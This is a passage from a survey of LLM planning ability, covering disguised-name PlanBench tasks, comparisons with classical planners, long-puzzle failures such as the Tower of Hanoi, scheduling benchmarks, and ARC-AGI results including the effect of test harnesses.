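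Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all the problems under every set of names, taking about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer. o1-preview averaged 40 seconds on ordinary problems and 111 seconds on those with random names, and the group spent $1,897.55 on its o1 experiments in under a week. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, adds that other ways of using extra computation could do just as well at the same price. R1 nearly matched o1-preview on the ordinary problems at a twentieth of the cost.

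Kambhampati and colleagues called the progress impressive but regarded the new models as better generators of guesses, not as dependable planners. The models' success on half of the simplest disguised problems was consistent with that view. Newer models have largely closed the gap on this benchmark. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% across four PlanBench sets without help from a planner. Its scores varied so little between sets that its score on Mystery Blocksworld, one of the four, must also have been close to 97%.

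### New tasks and competition-winning planners

A high score on an old public benchmark may partly reflect training on it. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, reduced this risk by generating 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The tasks were also much larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld compared with five. The 2026 version of the paper includes Gemini 3.1 Pro.

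Each model received the rules and the task in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and the plan validator VAL checked whether the plan was correct. In the disguised version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects.

For comparison, the researchers ran three classical planners, which are unaffected by disguised names. The planners were LAMA, a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which had each won a track of the 2023 competition. Each planner had up to 30 minutes per task and 8 GiB of memory.

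| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 | 0 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0 |

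Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any of the planners, and with random names it still came within three tasks of the best planner. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the drops on disguised problems as confirmation that recent progress rests on knowledge of the world, not on symbolic search. That interpretation is reasonable for R1's result, and the other models' drops show that familiar names still help. But the interpretation can't explain a model that keeps 94% of its score when every name is a random string.

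The total hides large differences between the domains. Here are Gemini 3.1 Pro's results beside those of Scorpion Maidu, out of 45 tasks each:

| Domain | Gemini, ordinary names | Gemini, random names | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34 | 31 | 29 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 44 | 40 | 23 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 25 | 18 | 21 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 36 | 35 | 45 |
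| Rovers (collecting samples on a planet) | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 15 | 14 | 22 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 45 | 44 | 30 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 30 | 34 | 33 |

With ordinary names, Gemini solved 45 more tasks than the planner in four domains and 34 fewer in the other four, so its overall lead of 11 could easily be due to chance. Most of the 45 come from Childsnack and Spanner, where solutions repeat the same pattern of actions many times, as Corrêa and colleagues note. Across the other six domains, the planner leads by 181 tasks to 156. Choosing the best of the three planners for each domain would give 253 solved tasks, more than Gemini's 245. It is therefore fair to call Gemini competitive with the best planners, but whether it is better depends on the choice of domains.

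Success in a repetitive domain is also weaker evidence of planning, because once a model has worked out how to serve one child, it can serve the next in much the same way. Corrêa and colleagues found a similar shortcut in the model's Blocksworld traces, where it often put every block on the table and then built the goal from the bottom up. This method always works, although it wastes moves. A model that recalls it and applies it correctly to hundreds of unfamiliar blocks does more than retrieve a stored plan, but it doesn't need to search for one.

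Sokoban is a harder test because the agent can push boxes but not pull them. A box pushed into the wrong corner can never come out, so the agent has to consider the consequences of a push before making it. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about two thirds as many of these tasks as Scorpion Maidu, and its total fell by only one when the names were random.

### Whether the model saw through the disguise

A model might pass the test by recognising the domain behind the random names and using what it learned about that domain in training. Corrêa and colleagues looked for this in Gemini 3.1 Pro's traces. The model consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone, such as rules for pushing boxes around a grid. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

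Under the disguise, the model solved seven fewer tasks in the four domains it recognised (97, down from 104) and seven fewer in the four it didn't (134, down from 141). If recognition explained the model's success, its score should have fallen much further in the domains it didn't recognise. The model had only one attempt at each task, and its score in Transport rose by four under the disguise, so small differences within a domain mean little.

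The check relies on the trace, which is a weakness because the model could have used its knowledge of Spanner without naming it there. But recognising a domain doesn't always help much. A model that recognises Blocksworld can use the method of unstacking everything first, whereas recognising Sokoban doesn't tell it how to solve a new arrangement of boxes. Identifying a domain from a page of random strings is also an achievement in itself, given that GPT-4 could hardly use a translation key.

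Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much longer traces for the disguised tasks. Some reached the limit of 65,536 tokens, so the model may have failed some tasks because it ran out of tokens. The extra length suggests that the model was working something out, but part of that work may have been translating the disguised names.

A more serious problem is that a model can learn to ignore names without learning to plan in general. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 40,000 planning problems and solutions from ten domains. For one version of the model, they gradually replaced all the names with arbitrary symbols, using different symbols for each problem. On new problems disguised the same way, this version solved all 100 from Blocksworld and 71.4% overall, compared with 82.9% overall for a version trained and tested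 with ordinary names. Both versions failed all 500 problems from two domains they had not been trained on.

A model can score perfectly on disguised Blocksworld and still fail completely in an unfamiliar domain. In such domains, the small models mostly followed the rules for individual actions but kept looping without getting closer to the goal. They had learned something general about which actions are legal, but not how to choose among them.

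All eight domains in the study by Corrêa and colleagues were public before the models were trained, and developers can easily generate practice problems with scrambled names. Google and OpenAI don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check whether they did. This possibility is compatible with Kambhampati's view. He told Quanta Magazine in July 2026 that the models are probably drawing on an ever larger set of examples and clever reward signals. Belcamino and colleagues' results show that this can happen in a small model, but not that it happened in Gemini, which is far larger and was trained on far more varied material. Tasks in a newly invented domain, with random names, would test the two explanations much better than new tasks in old domains.

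### Cost, validity and the shortest plan

The classical planners ran on a single processor core and typically solved a task within seconds, while R1 alone needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. The table therefore compares systems with unequal resources, and the planners might have solved more tasks with more time and memory. A classical planner is still the sensible choice for anyone who already has a formal description of the problem.

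The models' plans also aren't guaranteed to be valid. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 ordinary tasks, whereas a classical planner that runs out of time doesn't return a wrong plan. A user can check a model's plan with VAL, but that adds an outside verifier. The lack of a guarantee is a reason to check each plan before trusting it, but it doesn't show that the model isn't planning, since people plan without guarantees too.

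Results are less favourable on tests of component skills. In *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel et al., 2026), most models scored below 65% on tasks such as identifying every action that is possible in a given state. A model can fail this task by omitting a single action and still write a valid plan, because a plan needs only one suitable action at each step. The result is therefore better evidence that models don't search systematically than that they can't plan at all.

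Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long. Finding a shortest plan is harder because the planner has to rule out every shorter alternative, and Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that classical planners keep a decisive advantage at this task. *LexiCon* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) tested models on it with added restrictions, such as a block that must never touch the table. OpenAI's o3 found a shortest plan for 76% of Blocksworld problems with one restriction, 30% with three and none with ten.

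R1's traces suggest why shortest plans are difficult for a reasoning model. Mantenoglou and colleagues found passages that resembled looking ahead, backtracking and checking restrictions. But R1 wrote one valid plan and then tried to shorten it, whereas a search program would keep several partial plans open and compare them. R1's approach can miss a much shorter plan. For comparison, an earlier paper also titled *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) gives a preliminary human score of 70% on shortest plans in unrestricted Blocksworld.

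### What reinforcement learning contributed

GPT-4.1 solved no disguised tasks and GPT-5 solved 152, the largest increase between successive models in the comparison. Corrêa and colleagues think the likely cause is GPT-5's training for reasoning. The PlanBench results fit this explanation, since only reasoning models made real progress on disguised problems there. But the two models may also differ in size, data and much else, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLVR.

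DeepSeek's models allow a closer comparison because the company built both R1 and its ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3, from the same base model. Mantenoglou and colleagues tested V3 among a group of ordinary models and R1 among a group of reasoning models. The ordinary models usually failed to produce even a valid plan when a problem had more than one restriction, while the reasoning models often found shortest plans for problems with a few restrictions. A gap between V3 and R1 can't be due to their shared base model, but it would still reflect more than reinforcement learning, since R1 also trained on selected examples of reasoning and V3 had later training of its own.

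Belcamino and colleagues compared the same model before and after reinforcement learning. The model had first trained for one pass on the planning examples, and it solved 51.9% of new problems from the ten training domains. During reinforcement learning, it wrote three plans for each problem, and each plan earned a reward based on VAL's check: 1 if it was valid, 0.1 if it could be executed but missed the goal, and −0.1 if it broke a precondition. Halfway through one pass of this training, the model solved 80.1%.

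Despite this gain, the model still solved no problems in the two unfamiliar domains. RLVR strengthened a narrow skill here, much as the sharpening view would predict. Reinforcement learning on the original Qwen model, without the planning examples, had produced too few rewards to be useful. Similarly, in the experiments on combining skills, training stalled when complete solutions were too rare. However, the result on unfamiliar domains comes from one training run of a very small model, and ten domains may be too few to teach planning in general.

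None of these studies tested the most informative pair, DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero, which differ only by reinforcement learning. Both models are public, so researchers could give them the same disguised tasks in a new domain and allow hundreds of attempts, with VAL checking every plan. Lucky guesses would be far less of a problem than on the AIME, because every step of a 20-action plan has to be right. If R1-Zero still solved more tasks with that many attempts, that would be evidence that the training had extended the model's planning ability and not just made it more reliable.

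## Planning problems that grow longer

If a model only retrieves, it should fail once a puzzle is larger than those in its training text. Researchers therefore lengthen a puzzle without changing its rules and look for the size at which a model stops solving it. Frontier models have written valid plans of several hundred steps for classical planning tasks, but several well-known tests with growing puzzles ended in near-total failure. The argument that models only retrieve relies on accuracy falling as puzzles grow, but a model with a sound plan can also fail because mistakes in carrying it out accumulate.

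### How small errors add up

Suppose a model carries out each step correctly with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them. It then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the length of task that the model completes with probability s:

length = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
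|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

A model with a perfect plan and 99.9% accuracy per step still fails a 1,000-step task nearly two-thirds of the time.

A constant error rate per move can even look like a sudden collapse in the share of puzzles solved. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks has 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. A model with 99% accuracy per move would solve 53% of puzzles with six disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine.

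### Four puzzles from Apple

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces on a line swap sides without moving backwards. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Blocks World is a version of Blocksworld with a limited number of stacks. The models included R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and each made 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

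| Puzzle | Size at which accuracy had collapsed | Moves in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 8 or 9 disks | 255 or 511 |
| Checker Jumping | 4 pieces of each colour | 24 |
| River Crossing | 3 actors and 3 agents | 11 |
| Blocks World | 30 blocks | Grows roughly in line with the number of blocks |

The sizes are approximate and differ between models. R1, for instance, still solved 18% of Hanoi puzzles with eight disks. As the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models also began to write shorter traces, although they had plenty of tokens left.

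Shojaee and colleagues also compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and Claude with and without a reasoning trace, giving both models in each pair the same total number of tokens. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both failed on large ones. On MATH-500, the ordinary models did roughly as well as the reasoning models with equal tokens. The gap on medium puzzles is therefore some evidence that reasoning training does more than reduce the number of attempts a model needs.

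A constant error rate per move doesn't fit the Hanoi results. Claude solved puzzles with five disks, which take 31 moves, almost every time. If it solved 95% of those and its error rate stayed constant, it should have solved about 66% of puzzles with eight disks, which take 255 moves, but it solved almost none. Its first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50, and it sometimes went wrong earlier with 12 disks than with 10. Its error rate must have risen with the number of disks, perhaps because it had to track more positions or because it reasoned less about each move. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, likewise attributes collapse in this puzzle to limits on tracking its state.

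### Output limits and impossible puzzles

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) argued that the models had run out of tokens. Each Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens to list, so a 64,000-token limit is enough for 12 disks but not for 13. This objection is right about the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those with more than 12 disks from a revised version. But it can't explain failures with eight disks, where the answer needs only about 2,550 tokens.

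Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that models end long answers early even when they have room to continue. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But stopping early doesn't explain a wrong move among the first 50. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the early-stopping explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position. It still began to fail at around eight disks.

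Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was stronger. The original test included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution, and counted failures on them against the models. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases too. They point out that the models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, which is solvable.

Those failures still don't show that reasoning models in general can't solve the puzzle. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two. It also reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which took up to 200 crossings. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three. In this puzzle, the need to search was a bigger obstacle than length. When the boat holds four, two pairs can cross and one can return, repeatedly, so the solution is long but needs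 almost no search. With five pairs and a boat for three, few sequences of crossings work, and the model has to find one.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They usually wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, so they evidently knew the method. This is weak evidence of planning, though, because the program is a standard exercise that must appear many times in training text.

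*A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini, without tools, declared some solvable River Crossing puzzles impossible. When it could run Python, it tried a puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat that holds four. Its first method failed in its own simulation, so it switched to another, which worked. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, had the same tools but submitted an invalid solution without detecting the error. These are single examples, and the simulation that checked the solution ran outside the model, but o4-mini wrote that check and acted on the result.

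### Carrying out a plan that is already known

Supplying the plan is one way to separate planning from execution. Shojaee and colleagues gave models a recursive procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, and their accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. If the models already knew the procedure, as Lawsen's test suggests, supplying it was unlikely to help. The result suggests that the models execute plans unreliably, which is a different limitation from having no plan.

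Shojaee and colleagues answer that supplying a procedure didn't help in Checker Jumping either, where models were less likely to know one already. But the Checker Jumping procedure was to try each legal move and backtrack from dead ends. A model following it still has to search, so its failure could come from searching badly.

Sinha and colleagues removed the need for planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then a list of words whose numbers had to be added up. The list served as the plan, and each step was one lookup and one addition. They measured how many steps a model could complete in a single response with at least 80% accuracy. When it had to answer immediately, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete four steps. R1, which wrote a reasoning trace first, completed more than 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. For GPT-5,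 that corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps.

They also found that earlier mistakes can cause later ones. In a version with one word per turn, they replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones. Even very large models that answered without a reasoning trace then made more errors on later turns. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on stayed just as accurate, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have weakened their tendency to continue patterns in the text. But the cause could be simpler, because the software also removed old traces from the history and the models seldom referred back to their earlier answers.

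In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) reduced Sokoban to a single corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between. The solution is to repeat one move the right number of times. They tested R1, GPT-5-mini and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B on corridors of 5 to 100 squares. Accuracy fell steadily beyond about 25 moves.

A corridor requires no decisions, so this is mainly a test of counting. Monti and colleagues reach a similar diagnosis, and their second experiment supports it. GPT-5-mini described the corridor in PDDL, and a classical planner then solved the problem as described. This helped only modestly. The descriptions were nearly always valid PDDL, but many implied the wrong number of moves, and a planner can't correct a wrong map. The failures are real, but they are little evidence of whether a model could plan with a map it had read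 correctly.

### Sliding tiles

Sliding-tile puzzles, in which a player slides numbered tiles into a single gap until they are in order, do require planning, because putting one tile in place can disturb the others. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) gave four models 50 random puzzles on a 3 × 3 board, where no puzzle needs more than 31 moves. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% with a prompt that demonstrated a simple search. It solved 68% when it was given a description of its error, the length of the shortest solution, and up to three more attempts from its last valid position.

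In another experiment, the software listed the legal moves and the model chose one at a time. No model solved a single puzzle, and GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position every time, which ended the attempt. Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models plan badly even when they don't have to keep track of the board. However, each request showed only the current board, the legal moves and the previous move, so the model had to plan afresh at every move and couldn't tell which earlier positions to avoid. A perfect planner would still have succeeded, but one that was right only some of the time could easily undo its own progress.

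A year later, Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, tested much newer models on 4 × 4 boards, some with blocked squares. Each model wrote a complete plan in one response, without tools or feedback, and had three attempts at each of 400 boards. The table groups the boards by the length of their shortest solution.

| Model | Solved, 10–40 moves | Solved, 50 or 60 moves | Average extra moves in successful plans, 10–40 | Average extra moves, 50 or 60 |
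|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100% | 100% | 8 | 71 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 10 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 13 | 99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5% | 64.2% | 28 | 182 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2% | 67.1% | 31 | 189 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 10.0% | 19 | 130 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 11.7% | 20 | 145 |

OpenAI's Astra solved the group of longest problems with plans that averaged about 126 moves. Its 1,200 plans contained roughly 62,000 moves, and no execution error invalidated any of them. Unreliable execution is therefore no longer a general barrier for plans of this length.

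The comparison with 2025 isn't exact because Cheng and Ling chose boards with a shortest solution in which every move brings a tile closer to its place, while random boards often require moving tiles away first. The best models also took detours, and Astra found a shortest plan in only 27% of its attempts at the shorter boards. A familiar method that places the tiles one by one would give similar results, much as unstacking every block first does in Blocksworld. The model would still have to adapt the method to each board and keep track of its effects for over 100 moves.

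The weaker models' failures are harder to explain. Most of their failed plans contained only legal moves but didn't reach the goal. Cheng and Ling call this a failure of coordination rather than execution. But the plans describe moves of the gap, so a model can keep every move legal by tracking only the gap and the blocked squares. It could lose track of the numbered tiles halfway through and continue with legal but useless moves. It would get the same score as a model that knew where every tile was and chose badly.

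No single explanation fits all the puzzle results. Errors in execution best explain the failures on the Tower of Hanoi and the corridors, where the method is simple or supplied. Poor search is a more likely cause in the tightest River Crossing puzzles, which have short solutions. Limited memory probably contributes to both, since a model that loses track of the position will make illegal moves and misjudge its options. The October 2026 results show that the strongest models have overcome all three problems on one family of puzzles, at lengths where weaker models failed.

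### Trips, shopping and schedules

Everyday planning problems get harder in another way, by adding requirements that a plan must meet at once. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to plan multi-day trips, minute by minute and within a budget, and to fill shopping carts using coupons. The models had to look up prices, opening hours and stock with software tools, and a program checked the results.

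GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort did best, answering 44.6% of the tasks completely correctly (54.2% in shopping and 35.0% in travel). With reasoning switched off, it got 4.5% overall. Claude 4.5 Opus gained much less from reasoning, rising from 26.3% to 33.9%. These comparisons measure the benefit of writing a reasoning trace, not of RLVR, because each model had the same training whether reasoning was on or off.

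Zhang and colleagues conclude that models struggle to combine correct parts into a coherent whole, but the low share of travel tasks that GPT-5.2 got entirely right doesn't by itself show this. On average, the model satisfied 88.5% of the eight basic conditions, such as feasible timing and correct costs, and it met all of the user's personal requirements in 83.3% of tasks. If failures were independent, it would get everything right in 31% of tasks (0.885⁸ × 0.833), slightly less often than it did. Some of the failures may still be failures of planning, such as a schedule that can't fit together.

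*PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts all the necessary information in the prompt, so models don't need tools. Its 467 problems include staff rotas, deliveries and emergency response, and another language model judged each plan against a checklist. GPT-5.4 at its highest setting satisfied 92% of the checklist items but met every requirement in only 63% of tasks. For R1, the figures were 74% and 33%.

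Scores were lower on problems with longer checklists, which is consistent with errors accumulating. GPT-5.4 solved 63% of problems with two to six items and 40% of those with 15 or more. But Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 38% of problems with only one item, so the number of requirements doesn't explain all the difficulty. About two thirds of GPT-5.4's classified failures were wrong calculations or assignments. Because that category includes both arithmetic slips and bad scheduling decisions, we can't use it to distinguish execution errors from planning errors. Forgotten constraints made up 15% of the classified failures, and losing track of the developing plan made up 11%. Newer models have overtaken GPT-5.4, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do in late 2026.

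Zhao and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning on planning problems carries over to other benchmarks. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 300 of their problems, then tested it on two travel-planning benchmarks and on Collie, a test of following detailed writing instructions.

| Benchmark | Before training | After 300 PlanningBench problems | After a similar number of problems written by people |
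|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 28.9% | 46.9% | 33.9% |
| ChinaTravel | 50.9% | 58.4% | 52.4% |
| Collie | 38.3% | 53.2% | 42.3% |

Training on problems with a clearly defined best answer worked better than training on problems that many different plans could satisfy. The first kind raised the average score on three tests of following instructions, including Collie, by 7.1 points, and the second raised it by 0.8. With the second kind, a plan that meets most requirements can be rewarded, so training does less to teach the model to make the whole plan consistent.

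The gains on TravelPlanner and ChinaTravel are more encouraging than the small planning model's complete failure in unfamiliar domains, but PlanningBench also includes routes and travel, so these benchmarks were not entirely new to the model. The large gain on Collie also suggests that the model learned to check off every requirement in a prompt, which would help with planning without improving its ability to search for a plan. And because there were only 300 problems, the training may mostly have made the model use an ability it already had more consistently. Testing the original model with many attempts per problem would help show whether it already had that ability.

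## ARC-AGI puzzles as a test of reasoning on unfamiliar tasks

The planning tests described so far state their rules or use well-known ones, so a model may have practised with the same rules under other names. In ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks, each puzzle has its own unstated rules, which a person or model has to work out from a few examples or by experiment. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published the first version in 2019.

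### Skill and the efficiency of learning it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, relative to its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the tasks. Skill at one task is poor evidence of intelligence in this sense, because developers can increase it as much as they like by adding training data or hand-written rules. Suppose two people start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at a card game, one after 10 games and the other after 10,000. The first is more intelligent by this definition. Ned Block's imaginary machine, which answers from a table of stored replies, could converse skillfully but could not learn to do anything else.

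A benchmark for this kind of intelligence needs tasks that the test-taker can't have practised. Chollet wrote the puzzles by hand, gave each a different rule and kept some of them secret. He also designed them to require only knowledge that young children have, such as counting, simple geometry and the idea that an object moves as a whole. A model that has processed most of the web should therefore have little advantage over a person.

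### Coloured grids

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. One public puzzle has green lines on a black background, and the rule is to turn yellow any black area that green cells completely enclose.

Language models usually receive the colours as numbers. With 0 for black, 3 for green and 4 for yellow, a very small puzzle of this kind would look like this:

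```
3 3 3 0 0 0        3 3 3 0 0 0
3 0 3 0 3 3   →    3 4 3 0 3 3
3 3 3 0 3 0        3 3 3 0 3 0
```

The black cell in the bottom right corner stays black because the edge of the grid doesn't count as a wall. The rule is easy to state, but a stored solution to another puzzle, such as "reflect the grid", doesn't help with this one.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules or make one rule depend on context. For example, a puzzle can include a key that pairs the number of holes in a shape with a colour, which the test-taker must use to colour other shapes. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the benchmarks, tested the puzzles on people and concluded in its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), that people could solve all of them without training.

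### The first reasoning models

Scaling up ordinary language models brought little progress on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024). The first reasoning models did somewhat better. In ARC Prize's tests, R1 solved about 16% of the puzzles, R1-Zero solved 14%, and o1 solved between 20% and 35%, depending on how long it reasoned.

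*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI puzzles when it produced 6 samples per puzzle. With 1,024 samples per puzzle, it scored 87.5%, but this took 172 times as much computation and cost thousands of dollars per puzzle. Most of o3's success therefore didn't depend on a huge number of attempts. Chollet called the result a surprising and important advance.

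OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize did not test a version without that training. Because the hidden puzzles had different rules, o3 could not have copied their solutions from the public ones. But it could have learned which operations tend to appear in ARC puzzles, such as filling, reflecting and counting, which would leave fewer possibilities to consider. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, and ARC Prize found that it solved 53% of ARC-AGI-1 at medium effort and no more than 3% of ARC-AGI-2.

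Reasoning models have since solved nearly all of both sets. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. These scores are weaker evidence of reasoning on unfamiliar tasks than o3's would have been without the practice, because the format is now familiar. Models can learn a great deal about this kind of puzzle even if the hidden answers stay secret. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called the numbers 3 and 6 green and magenta, the colours ARC puzzles use for them, although ARC Prize's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

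### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small games that the player explores turn by turn on a 64 × 64 grid. Nobody tells the player what the controls do, which object the player controls or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine the game's rules in harder ways. *Schema* (2026), a paper on agents that learn such games by writing programs, lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that ARC Prize uses to test models, and 55 private ones for a competition. People with no special training have solved every game.

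The score depends on how many actions a player needs, as well as on whether it finishes. For each completed level,

score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

with a maximum of 100%. If a person needs 10 actions, a model that needs 20 gets 25% and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Thinking is free, because only actions in the game count, but restarting a level costs an action, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains. The square discourages a model from trying every control until something works. It also exaggerates differences between models that finish the same levels, since cutting the number of actions by half quadruples the score.

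When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every frontier model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 0.37%. It had solved nearly two thirds of the planning tasks with random names, so it could evidently make long plans from rules in a prompt, but ARC-AGI-3 required it to find the rules first.

### Mistaking new games for old ones

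That spring, ARC Prize examined 160 replays and traces from the next two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures.

The most frequent failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move that one control rotated a container, and by its sixth that another dipped the container in paint. Both facts were in its trace, so its observations were good enough, but it never formed a plan that combined the two controls to paint the target pattern.

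The models also mistook unfamiliar games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a bat, and wasted its moves acting on that theory. We would expect this from approximate retrieval, in which a model matches the screen to something in its training data and then follows the rules of the wrong game.

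A third failure shows why finishing a level is weak evidence of understanding. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while working from the wrong theory that a click teleported its character. The level could be completed despite this error. On the second level, which required pushing shapes into matching outlines, the model kept the same theory and got stuck.

### What the harness lets a model remember

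In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, almost four times the record of 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had set earlier that month. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) attributes the result to strong logical reasoning. Five days later, OpenAI argued that the earlier record had understated its model's ability because of the harness, the software that controls what a model sees and remembers during a test.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two problems with the official harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to interpret the game again from its past moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them off, a step known as compaction. With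 these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many tokens.

Neither change gives the model any information about a particular game, so the reasoning that raised the score came from the model. But comparing the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2% isn't fair, because GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public games than on the semi-private ones even with the official harness, and Opus 5 might also have scored higher if it had kept its reasoning.

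ARC Prize now reports scores from two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own method of preserving reasoning and shortening long conversations. The table combines figures from The Decoder, ARC Prize and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a news report on the foundation's December 4 results.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
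|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

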